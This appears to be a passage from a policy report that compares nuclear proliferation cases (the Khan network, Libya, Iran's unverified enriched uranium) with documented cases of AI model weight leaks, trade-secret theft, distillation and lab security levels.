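China has never admitted the transfer, and denied it when American officials raised it privately in the 1980s. In 2009 the Chinese Foreign Ministry would not discuss Khan's specific claims and said only that China strictly observed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had joined the treaty in 1992, ten years after the flight. Pakistan's foreign ministry called the Post's report "baseless" (Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009)).

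Khan is a poor witness. He was under house arrest when the Post published his account, and he wanted to show that he had acted on his government's orders. In Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), the nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis notes that Khan repeated North Korea's claim to have received 200 kg of plutonium from Russia in the mid-1950s. That would have been about two thirds of what the Soviet Union could separate from its entire 1955 production, and Lewis finds no trace of such a transfer in studies of the Soviet archives. He suspects that Khan would say almost anything to avoid blame for his own sales.

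Some of the story also comes from a document that the public cannot check. Fox News published several of Khan's papers in 2011, including the letter to his wife, which mentions the drawings, the 50 kg and the gas. Those papers do not include the details of the 1982 flight or the remark about a gift. In Arms Control Wonk's *Where Are The Rest of Khan's Docs?* (2011), Lewis concludes that these apparently come from a five-page summary that the Post saw and nobody has released. The date of the flight is also uncertain, since *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017), a blog post quoting another text, gives 1981. According to Fox News' *New A.Q. Khan Documents Suggest Pakistan Spread Nuclear Weapon Technology*, a Pakistani intelligence report based on Khan's interrogation does not mention China. The omission is unsurprising, because Pakistan gave the report to Western intelligence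 agencies instead of letting them question him.

There is evidence for the blueprint besides Khan's own account. In early 2004, American and British intelligence found Chinese-language material among weapon documents that Libya had bought from his network. Albright and Hinderstein say the design is probably that of a warhead China tested on a missile in 1966, and they think the documents strikingly confirm earlier reports of Chinese help.

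The uranium transfer is less certain. Fred McGoldrick, a State Department nonproliferation official at the time, told Smith and Warrick that the United States learned of both transfers in the 1980s. Other officials said that particles on nuclear-related materials from Pakistan carried signatures of the Chinese bomb programme. Such particles can show that Chinese material was present, but they may have come from another shipment, and they do not confirm the figure of 50 kg. The transfer probably happened, because American officials had concluded that it did long before Khan's papers came out. Khan is the main source for the quantity, the loan and the gift.

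### Why inspectors could not follow the material

Pakistan has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it never signed the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the treaty requires. It accepted inspections only at particular facilities, such as its power reactor at Karachi, under separate agreements. None of these covered Kahuta, so Pakistan did not have to declare the plant, the gas fed into it or the enriched uranium it produced, and inspectors have never worked there.

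China was also outside the treaty, and did not join the IAEA until 1984. Khan argued that the deal broke no treaty obligation because neither country had signed. His legal argument was reasonable, at least for 1982.

Treaty membership would have changed China's and Pakistan's legal obligations more than what inspectors could see. The treaty forbids a nuclear-armed member to help another state build a bomb, and it would have required Pakistan to declare the ingots. But it does not require nuclear-armed members to account for their military stocks, so inspectors would have had no Chinese records showing that 50 kg was missing. Inspectors at the time mostly checked what a state had declared. In Pakistan, they would have been more likely to find Kahuta, a large industrial site, than five boxes of ingots in storage.

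In June 1979 Gerard Smith, the American ambassador for nonproliferation, had Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, briefed on Pakistan's centrifuge and reprocessing work. Smith thought there was still "some time" to stop it, but Eklund was less hopeful. Even after the briefing, Eklund had no right to send inspectors.

Suppliers could have demanded inspections as a condition of sale. China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Pakistan in 1986 and, according to Swarajya's *Declassified CIA Files Reveal The Depth Of China-Pakistan Nuclear Cooperation*, did not ask Pakistan to open its installations to the IAEA. In 1992 China promised inspections at a power reactor it was selling to Pakistan but rejected an American request to insist on them at every Pakistani nuclear site. China did not publicly promise to withhold help from uninspected facilities until May 1996, after a Chinese firm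 had sold Pakistan ring magnets for enrichment.

### What other governments knew

Several governments knew about Khan early. Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he joined FDO. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more (Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). Laufer also reports that American officials twice talked the Dutch out of arresting him, but dates this to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Khan was already living in Pakistan. Both accounts give the same motive, though Lubbers's relies only on his memory.

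The Dutch were slow to warn their partners. In January 1980 a British member of parliament complained that the Dutch had known of the breach at Urenco for four years before telling Britain. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that she had made her concern "very clear" to her Dutch counterpart (Hansard (1980)).

American intelligence knew more about Kahuta than about Pakistan's dealings with China. It had learned of the plant by early 1979, and in April President Jimmy Carter cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan under a law against unsafeguarded nuclear work. But that September Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, told a presidential advisory committee that he did not think China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme, although by Khan's account the two countries had been exchanging technology for three years.

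After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance, so Carter waived the sanctions as long as Pakistan did not test a bomb. Ronald Reagan continued the policy. In July 1982 he sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Zia in secret that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about what Pakistani representatives were doing. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* notes that publicity could have put the aid at risk. Around the same time, Zia sent Khan to China for the uranium.

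By June 1983 the State Department had "unambiguous evidence" of a Pakistani weapons programme and had concluded that China had helped with fissile material and possibly with bomb design. But the United States also valued China as a partner against the Soviet Union and a large potential market for American reactors. In January 1984 the Chinese premier, Zhao Ziyang, said at a White House dinner that his country did not help others develop nuclear weapons, and that April the two governments initialled a nuclear trade agreement. Soon afterwards, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing*, observers reported that Chinese scientists were still working at Kahuta. McGoldrick defended Washington's public silence as ordinary diplomacy with a government whose behaviour it hoped to change.

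In a 1985 compromise, Congress allowed aid to continue if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. That December American officials were discussing reports that it had acquired one in October (Defense Intelligence Agency's *Pakistan-China* (1985)), but the certifications continued until 1990. By then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and American intelligence agencies agreed that Pakistan had assembled several bomb cores. President George H. W. Bush refused to certify, and the aid stopped.

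## Libya and Iran: weapon information without the material

Khan offered Pakistan's centrifuge technology to Libya in 1984, and over the next two decades he and a network of suppliers sold it to both Libya and Iran. Libya also received plans for a Chinese nuclear warhead, but it had never enriched any uranium when it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003. It is the clearest example of a state that had a bomb design without the material to build it. Iran received less information about bombs and used the centrifuge designs to build an enrichment industry, so its history is closer to Pakistan's. Since June 2025, inspectors have lost track of the uranium Iran enriched.

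### What Libya bought

Libya turned Khan down at first. After their meeting in January 1984, a senior Libyan official decided that the project needed more scientific and industrial capacity than the country had, according to the IAEA's summary of its investigation, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Around 1990 Libya changed its mind and paid for drawings and parts of a centrifuge the IAEA calls the L-1. The Libyans thought the information was worth less than they had paid. The United Nations imposed an embargo in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

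Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200. In September 2000 it received two of a more advanced model, the L-2. It then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000.

Libya received the bomb design in late 2001 or early 2002. Warrick and Slevin (2004) reported in *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* that Libyan officials later gave it to inspectors in two white shopping bags from an Islamabad tailor. The bags contained drawings and step-by-step instructions for making and assembling the parts of an implosion bomb. An expert who had reviewed the papers said they specified how tightly to turn the bolts and which glue to use.

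The design resembled a weapon that China tested in the 1960s and later passed to Pakistan. Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Design That Ended Up in Libya* quotes Albright and Hinderstein's estimate that the warhead weighed about 500 kg and was less than a metre across. The bundle also included handwritten English notes from lectures by Chinese weapon experts. The note-takers had added rude remarks about the rival programme at Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, so they probably worked for Khan.

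A few key parts of the design were missing. The officials who spoke to Warrick and Slevin did not say which parts and could only guess why. The missing papers might have been lost, or the network might have held them back until Libya paid more. Others thought the network had included the whole design for free with the centrifuges. Libyan scientists told inspectors that they had not studied the papers seriously and did not know anything was missing.

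The IAEA was sceptical, and its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004) called Libya's lack of interest surprising, given how much effort was going into enrichment. Inspectors visited universities, missile workshops and military institutes. They also visited the Great Man-Made River, a huge irrigation project that press reports had linked to secret weapons work, and found no weapons work there. Some sites had machine tools that could have helped a bomb programme, but none was set up to make weapon parts.

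By 2008 the agency had concluded that Libya lacked the capability to design or manufacture nuclear weapon components. It was less certain about whether Libya had tried. It had found no sign of an attempt, but it described Libya's claim to have done nothing with the papers as "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement.

Besides lacking fissile material, Libya had an incomplete design, no factory for the parts and no missile that could carry the warhead. This weakens Libya as a test of the claim about stolen information, because a state with more industry might have completed the design and made the parts while it waited for uranium.

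Libya also had plans for making plutonium. In the 1980s an intermediary supplied two boxes of microfiches with detailed designs for several nuclear plants. One was a pilot reprocessing plant that would have recovered about 10 kg of plutonium a year, a little more than the IAEA's figure for one bomb. Engineers had drawn up the plans in 1986 without knowing who the client was. The most sensitive sections were missing, and the numbering suggested there had been more boxes. Inspectors found no equipment for any of these plants in Libya.

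### How far Libya was from a bomb

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which take account of both the amount of uranium and how far a plant separates the isotopes. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the standard formula:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in them. Suppose a plant turns natural uranium (0.72% uranium-235) into weapon-grade uranium (90%) and leaves 0.4% in the waste. Each kilogram of product takes 280 kg of natural uranium and about 169 SWU. Glaser (2008) modelled a complete plant in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* and arrived at 165 SWU, the figure used here.

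One significant quantity, the IAEA's planning figure for a bomb, is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. Producing it takes:

- 27.8 × 165 = about 4,600 SWU;
- 27.8 × 280 = about 7,800 kg of natural uranium.

Glaser estimates that Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge performs 2 to 3 SWU a year and its successor, the P-2, 5 to 6. In August 2004 the IAEA reported that the L-1 and L-2 drawings had a number of features in common with those two machines, so the same figures should roughly apply. At 2.5 SWU for the L-1 and 5 to 6 for the L-2, Libya's purchases come to:

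| Machines | SWU a year | Time for one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 complete L-2 | 10–12 | 380–460 years |
| 20 complete L-1 | 50 | about 90 years |
| 220 L-1, if Libya had completed them all | 550 | about 8 years |
| 10,000 L-2, as ordered | 50,000–60,000 | 4–5 weeks |

The first two rows overstate Libya's capability. According to Wood and colleagues, gas has to pass through 30 to 40 stages of first-generation centrifuges to reach weapon grade, so 20 machines are too few. Libya began installing linked groups of 9, 19 and 64 L-1 machines in late 2000, but had completed none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Large numbers of L-2 parts began arriving that December, but without rotors, the spinning tubes in which the separation happens. Libya said it never put uranium into any of the machines, and the IAEA found no reason to doubt this.

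Using South African court papers, Glaser also examines a plant of 5,832 P-1 machines that the network apparently proposed for Libya. It would have made 88.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, or about three significant quantities. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported a more cautious rule of thumb, that about 3,000 centrifuges can produce enough for one bomb in a year. By either estimate, the machines Libya ordered would have supplied several bombs a year.

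The plant would also have needed uranium hexafluoride gas. Libya arranged to buy 20 tonnes from the network and received about two. Those two tonnes contained about 1.35 tonnes of uranium, enough to make about 5 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or less than a fifth of a significant quantity. Even the full 20 tonnes would have been too little for two bombs, and 10,000 L-2 machines would have used it up in about two months.

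Yet Libya had plenty of uranium. Between 1978 and 1981 it had imported 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake, a concentrate made from ore, from Niger. The yellowcake contained 1,587 tonnes of uranium, enough for about 200 significant quantities. But Libya could not turn it into hexafluoride gas. A conversion plant it ordered from a Japanese company in 1984 came without the equipment for making hexafluoride and without instructions for assembly or operation. In 1995 Libyan scientists asked their government for equipment to make 15 to 30 tonnes of the gas a year, enough for one to three bombs, but the government did not obtain the equipment.

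Libya therefore mostly lacked equipment. It had the centrifuge drawings and the ore, but not the rotors, gas or a working conversion plant. Suppliers had to manufacture each of these and ship it to Libya, and governments could intercept the shipments.

### How the programme came to light

Routine inspections did not uncover the programme. Libya had been under comprehensive safeguards since July 1980, and over the next 23 years it imported uranium compounds and ran nuclear experiments without reporting them. Some of the experiments took place at the Tajura research centre, a site inspectors already knew about. Between 1984 and 1990, Libya secretly irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in the centre's declared Soviet-built reactor. It later said that it had separated plutonium from two of them. Libyan scientists also carried out conversion experiments at Tajura in an undeclared facility.

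In 1982 Libya asked the IAEA for help with one of the steps it lacked, the production of uranium fluorides. The agency's technical cooperation department, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, did not provide that help, but in 1985 it ran a small training project in fluoride chemistry.

The agency knew about much of the yellowcake. Libya reported the roughly 1,000 tonnes of uranium that arrived after its safeguards agreement took effect, and had no duty to report the rest. But full nuclear accounting begins only after the yellowcake stage, and Libya had not accepted the Additional Protocol, which would have given inspectors wider access. Jon Wolfsthal, a nonproliferation expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that outsiders had known of Libya's interest in nuclear technology, but that "the duration and the depth of it is surprising."

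American and British intelligence agencies found the programme by watching Khan's suppliers. In October 2003 they had the cargo ship BBC China diverted on its way to Libya, and officials removed centrifuge parts. Libya was already in secret talks with both governments, so the seizure was probably not its only reason for giving up the programme. It announced its decision on 19 December 2003 and invited the IAEA to check its account. The search had missed one container of L-2 centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004 and which Libya reported to the IAEA.

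Once Libya cooperated, material control worked well, if slowly. Inspectors counted 6,367 drums of yellowcake in a desert store, tested 160 chosen at random and took samples from another 23. The count matched Libya's records and the producers' documents. The centrifuges went to the United States, where officials displayed 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of Libyan nuclear equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

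The suppliers were harder to account for. The IAEA traced manufacturing and shipping through 13 countries. In June 2004 a State Department official told the Arms Control Association that some components Libya had ordered were still missing. The suppliers might have cheated Libya or taken the parts back, or someone else might have them.

A centrifuge plant is also hard to find from outside. Wood and colleagues compare its power use, about 160 watts per square metre, with that of an ordinary food business. Older gaseous diffusion plants use about 10,000 watts per square metre. Hardly any gas leaks from a centrifuge plant, so air sampling works only within a few kilometres and is little help unless inspectors already know where to look.

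### Weapon files that anyone could copy

Libya received its centrifuge drawings on two compact discs. One contained a full set for the L-1, with manuals for assembling and testing the machine, and the other had similar data for the L-2. Libya said it had received the bomb design only on paper. In its May 2004 report, the IAEA said this was practically impossible to prove or disprove.

In 2008 the IAEA reported that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on nuclear weapon design, existed as electronic files, "enabling easier use and dissemination". The agency had learned from members of the network, their computers and several governments that the group had access to a substantial amount of information on making a weapon. Some members had documents on turning highly enriched uranium into metal, casting and machining it, and testing weapon components. The agency did not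 report how complete the files were, how many copies existed or who else had received them.

These files are the closest nuclear precedent for a stolen AI model in how easily they could be copied. Libya's paper documents went into storage abroad under an IAEA seal, but the seal could not show whether anyone had copied them beforehand. Seals work well on containers of uranium because uranium cannot be copied. Investigators who recover a disk learn that at least one copy existed, but they cannot tell from the disk whether others remain.

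The centrifuge files were just as easy to copy, but Libya's experience suggests that a complete set of drawings is of limited use without suppliers and engineers.

### A bomb design from public sources

A state may not need to steal a bomb design. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested how far physicists could get without secret information. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might be next to build a bomb.

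In the Nth Country Experiment, "three young PhD physicists, working part-time," reached a workable weapon design in about three years, according to a State Department announcement in the National Security Archive's collection. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) identifies them as Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden. They used only open sources and designed an implosion bomb. Inventing that type of bomb twenty years earlier had required Los Alamos, but the later physicists had the great advantage of knowing that implosion worked.

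Nobody built the bomb, so the evidence that it would have worked is indirect. According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicists based their conclusion that they had succeeded partly on reactions to their briefings. Civilian officials were stunned, while weapon scientists were not surprised. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were more critical, writing that Livermore's own calculations, made with computer codes the three physicists did not have, disagreed with the design on some points. The government has blacked out so much of their critique that outsiders cannot judge how serious the disagreement was.

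If the design was sound, a competent state that steals a basic bomb design saves about three years of part-time work by a very small team. It could do the design work while its plants were producing fissile material, in which case the theft might not get it a bomb any sooner. This supports the view that fissile material is harder to obtain than a design. Wood and colleagues also call producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

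However, the experiment covered only part of what a real bomb programme would have to do. The physicists produced a design on paper, whereas the documents in Libya also explained how to manufacture the parts and were based on a weapon China had already tested. That information could save a state years of trial and error. The experiment also depended on well-trained physicists, and in 1984 a Libyan official thought his country lacked the people even for an enrichment programme.

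### Iran's centrifuges and the uranium nobody can verify

Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts from the network in 1987. According to Wood and colleagues, the programme stayed secret until August 2002, when sources outside government revealed it. Like Libya, Iran was under comprehensive safeguards throughout. It began testing its first complete group of 164 linked centrifuges in April 2006, almost 19 years after the drawings arrived. For some of that time, it had suspended part of the work under a diplomatic agreement.

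Unlike Libya, Iran eventually built an enrichment industry. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) thought it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network's help. Information about enrichment helped Iran end its shortage of fissile material, as it had helped Pakistan, though Iran took much longer.

The network also gave Iran a document of about 15 pages on how to turn uranium hexafluoride into metal and cast the metal into hemispheres, the shape used in the core of an implosion bomb. Iran told inspectors that the network had supplied the document along with the centrifuge papers, without being asked. The document covers one stage of manufacture and is far from a complete bomb design. The IAEA noted in 2008 that members of the network held related documents that were more up to date, so later customers could have obtained better instructions.

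By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapon grade. In the plant proposed to Libya, the last step, from 60% to 90%, needed only 128 of the 5,832 machines and 2.4% of the separative work, by Glaser's figures. At 60%, Iran's stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has warned that the stock could be enough for as many as 10 bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

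Inspectors knew the size of this stock because they were visiting Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing some of those sites, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. This chronology comes from the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November 2026.

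In that report Grossi wrote that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that this means inspectors have been unable to check the material's movement, storage or condition for so long that their records no longer show where it is. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they cannot verify the 440.9 kg or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency therefore cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use, though this does not show that Iran has moved any of it into a weapons programme.

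A second war began on 28 February 2026, and strikes hit more nuclear facilities. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor that September but had no access to Iran's other main nuclear sites. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations, the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran says it cannot resume normal inspections while the United States threatens further attacks.

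On 12 June 2025, Iran also declared to the IAEA an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. They had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. The IAEA places the plant at Isfahan but does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In June 2026, Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched uranium was still near this plant, where it had been before the first strikes.

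If inspectors return, they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with the last measured amount, 440.9 kg. A shortfall would be a reason to suspect that Iran had hidden some of it, but the bombing may also have buried or scattered part of it, and it could be difficult to tell which had happened.

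## AI weight theft: what has been documented so far

By late November 2026, no government or AI company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. People with authorised access have leaked less advanced models, and these leaks are the only cases here in which the recipients got a finished model. A court has convicted a Google engineer of stealing technical documents, and American agencies accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones.

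On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to illegally access their weights, and about the companies' defences. He warned that Chinese theft of an advanced model's weights could wipe out the American lead with a single click. Reuters saw the letters, and its reporter Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights were known. The companies did not immediately respond to her request for comment.

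Senators had asked similar questions that April. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they asked whether the company believed it could "robustly secure model weights" against Chinese actors, and how many people had privileged access to them. Amazon also had to explain how it vets and monitors staff with this access, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

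On the date of Khanna's letters, OpenAI found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged one of its engineers, a Saudi national, with trying to intercept conversations, but have not yet proved the charge. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The case is evidence that someone tried to learn the company's secrets, but it does not show that a model was stolen.

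On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. One of its five headline findings is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, but none of the five is about stolen weights. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published.

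### Two leaks of weights

In February 2023 Meta offered Llama, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. According to Meta's paper on Llama, training the largest model took about three weeks on 2,048 chips. At two bytes per weight, that model takes up about 130 gigabytes, and anyone who downloaded it had the model without having to train it.

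The second leak involved Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. The model was a compressed copy of an older one, which Mistral had built by further training Meta's Llama 2.

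No evidence connects a state to either leak. Both companies had already sent the weights to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how hard it is to steal a model that a company keeps on its own machines. They show that a company cannot recall weights once they are public. The public learned of both leaks because the leakers posted the files, which a spy would have no reason to do.

### Technical secrets from Google

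Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files covered:

- Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and the systems built around them;
- its systems of graphics processors, the other main type of AI chip;
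- the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer;
- a network card that Google designed for those machines.

Accounts of how much he took vary. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files. NDTV Profit reports more than 1,000 files in a later indictment and more than 2,000 pages in the trial evidence. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) puts the total at about 14,000 pages.

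While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. One of its documents cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the files and that nobody had shown he used them commercially.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the country's first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence could not prove Ding knew or intended,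 when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, about twice the top of the recommended range.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which comprised five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

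Ding's theft is the closest match in AI to the theft of nuclear designs, though it is more like A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge drawings than the theft of a bomb design. Like Khan, who took plans for machines that enrich uranium, Ding took plans for the machines that train models, so the recipient would still have to buy or make the machines, run them and wait for the product. Khan's drawings led to a working enrichment plant within three years. No comparable result is known from Ding's files, and Zhisuan would also have needed advanced chips.

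Intent was hard to prove in both cases. Dutch investigators could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secret data, and American prosecutors could not prove that Ding meant to help a government. A trial can therefore establish that someone took secrets without settling whether a state was behind the theft.

### Outputs and distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The current dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use.

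In April 2026 the White House accused China of running "industrial-scale" campaigns of this kind. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed public accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The table gives the agencies' main claims, with details on Z.AI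 from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

| Company | Period | Some of the American models used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Coding and customer service |
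| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | Improving M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Improving Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

Some details in the agencies' lists are questionable. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of both, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes. These problems are a reason to treat the lists with care, but they do not refute the general charge.

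China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It also said that distillation was "a common practice", including among American companies, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)). The claim that distillation is common defends the practice without denying that it took place. CNA's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that in July Beijing had accused American developers of using Chinese examples to train their own models.

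Three weeks after the advisory, OpenAI described a campaign, begun on 1 July, to copy the hidden reasoning its models do before they answer. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether everyone involved belonged to one group. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports that the operators did not break into a database.

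A company that collects another model's outputs still has to train its own model on them. The agencies say these outputs make development much faster and cheaper, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even 10 billion tokens of output from American models would be only about 0.07% of that, so most of the training would have used other text. The distilled text may be far more useful per token, because it contains worked answers to hard problems.

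The same arithmetic shows a weakness in compute thresholds. Training computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so one further pass over 10 billion tokens would take about 0.07% of the original computation. A company that already has a good base model, whether trained in-house or downloaded, could do this in a run far too small to cross a threshold meant for frontier training. Distillation still requires a training run that inspectors could look for, but that run may be small.

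A thief who has the weights doesn't need to train the model and needs only the chips to run it. The stolen copy has all of the original's abilities, including any that the developer blocks for ordinary users, whereas a distilled model learns only from the original's answers.

### Which attackers the laboratories expect to stop

The first detailed framework for protecting weights came from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

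| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations |

A state that wanted a frontier model badly enough would belong in the last row. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from government security agencies.

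In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without state backing. It did not claim that they would stop sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year uses RAND's security levels as targets and recommends higher levels for more dangerous models, but these targets do not show how secure the company is.

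Security failures in 2026 give some idea of how well AI companies' defences work in practice. Vox reported several in November, and the Lebanese news site Lebanon24 summarised its report in Arabic. Ethical hackers took 72 hours to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. The founders of a start-up called Cathedral, all former staff of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, needed less than 12 hours to reach Anthropic's internal messages. Lebanon24 mentions no access to weights in either case, and a company may guard its weights much better than its messages. But these were small groups with far fewer resources than a foreign intelligence service.

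David Robinson, who worked on transparency in OpenAI's safety team until September, told Vox that time pressure had made it hard for the company to be careful enough. He said the pressure continued, although security had improved.

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies already worked at the two companies (NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*). His experience there gives his opinion on how they vet staff some weight, but he offered no evidence of any particular spy. Even if spies did work there, that would not prove that anyone had taken model weights.

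### Why nobody may miss a copied file

Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but a copied file of weights does not.

A company can still notice the copying as it happens, or find traces later in its records of who opened and moved the files. Both depend on keeping good records and having someone examine them. Ding was still working at Google seven months after prosecutors say he made his last upload. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs handed over the American bomb design in 1945, and the British did not arrest him until 1950.

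Otherwise a theft becomes public only if a participant talks, an intelligence service reveals it, or the thief uses the model where others can see it. A state could avoid the last of these by running the model only on its own closed networks. If it released the model under another name, outsiders might notice that its answers resembled an American model's, but a model distilled from the American one can show the same resemblance without any theft of weights.

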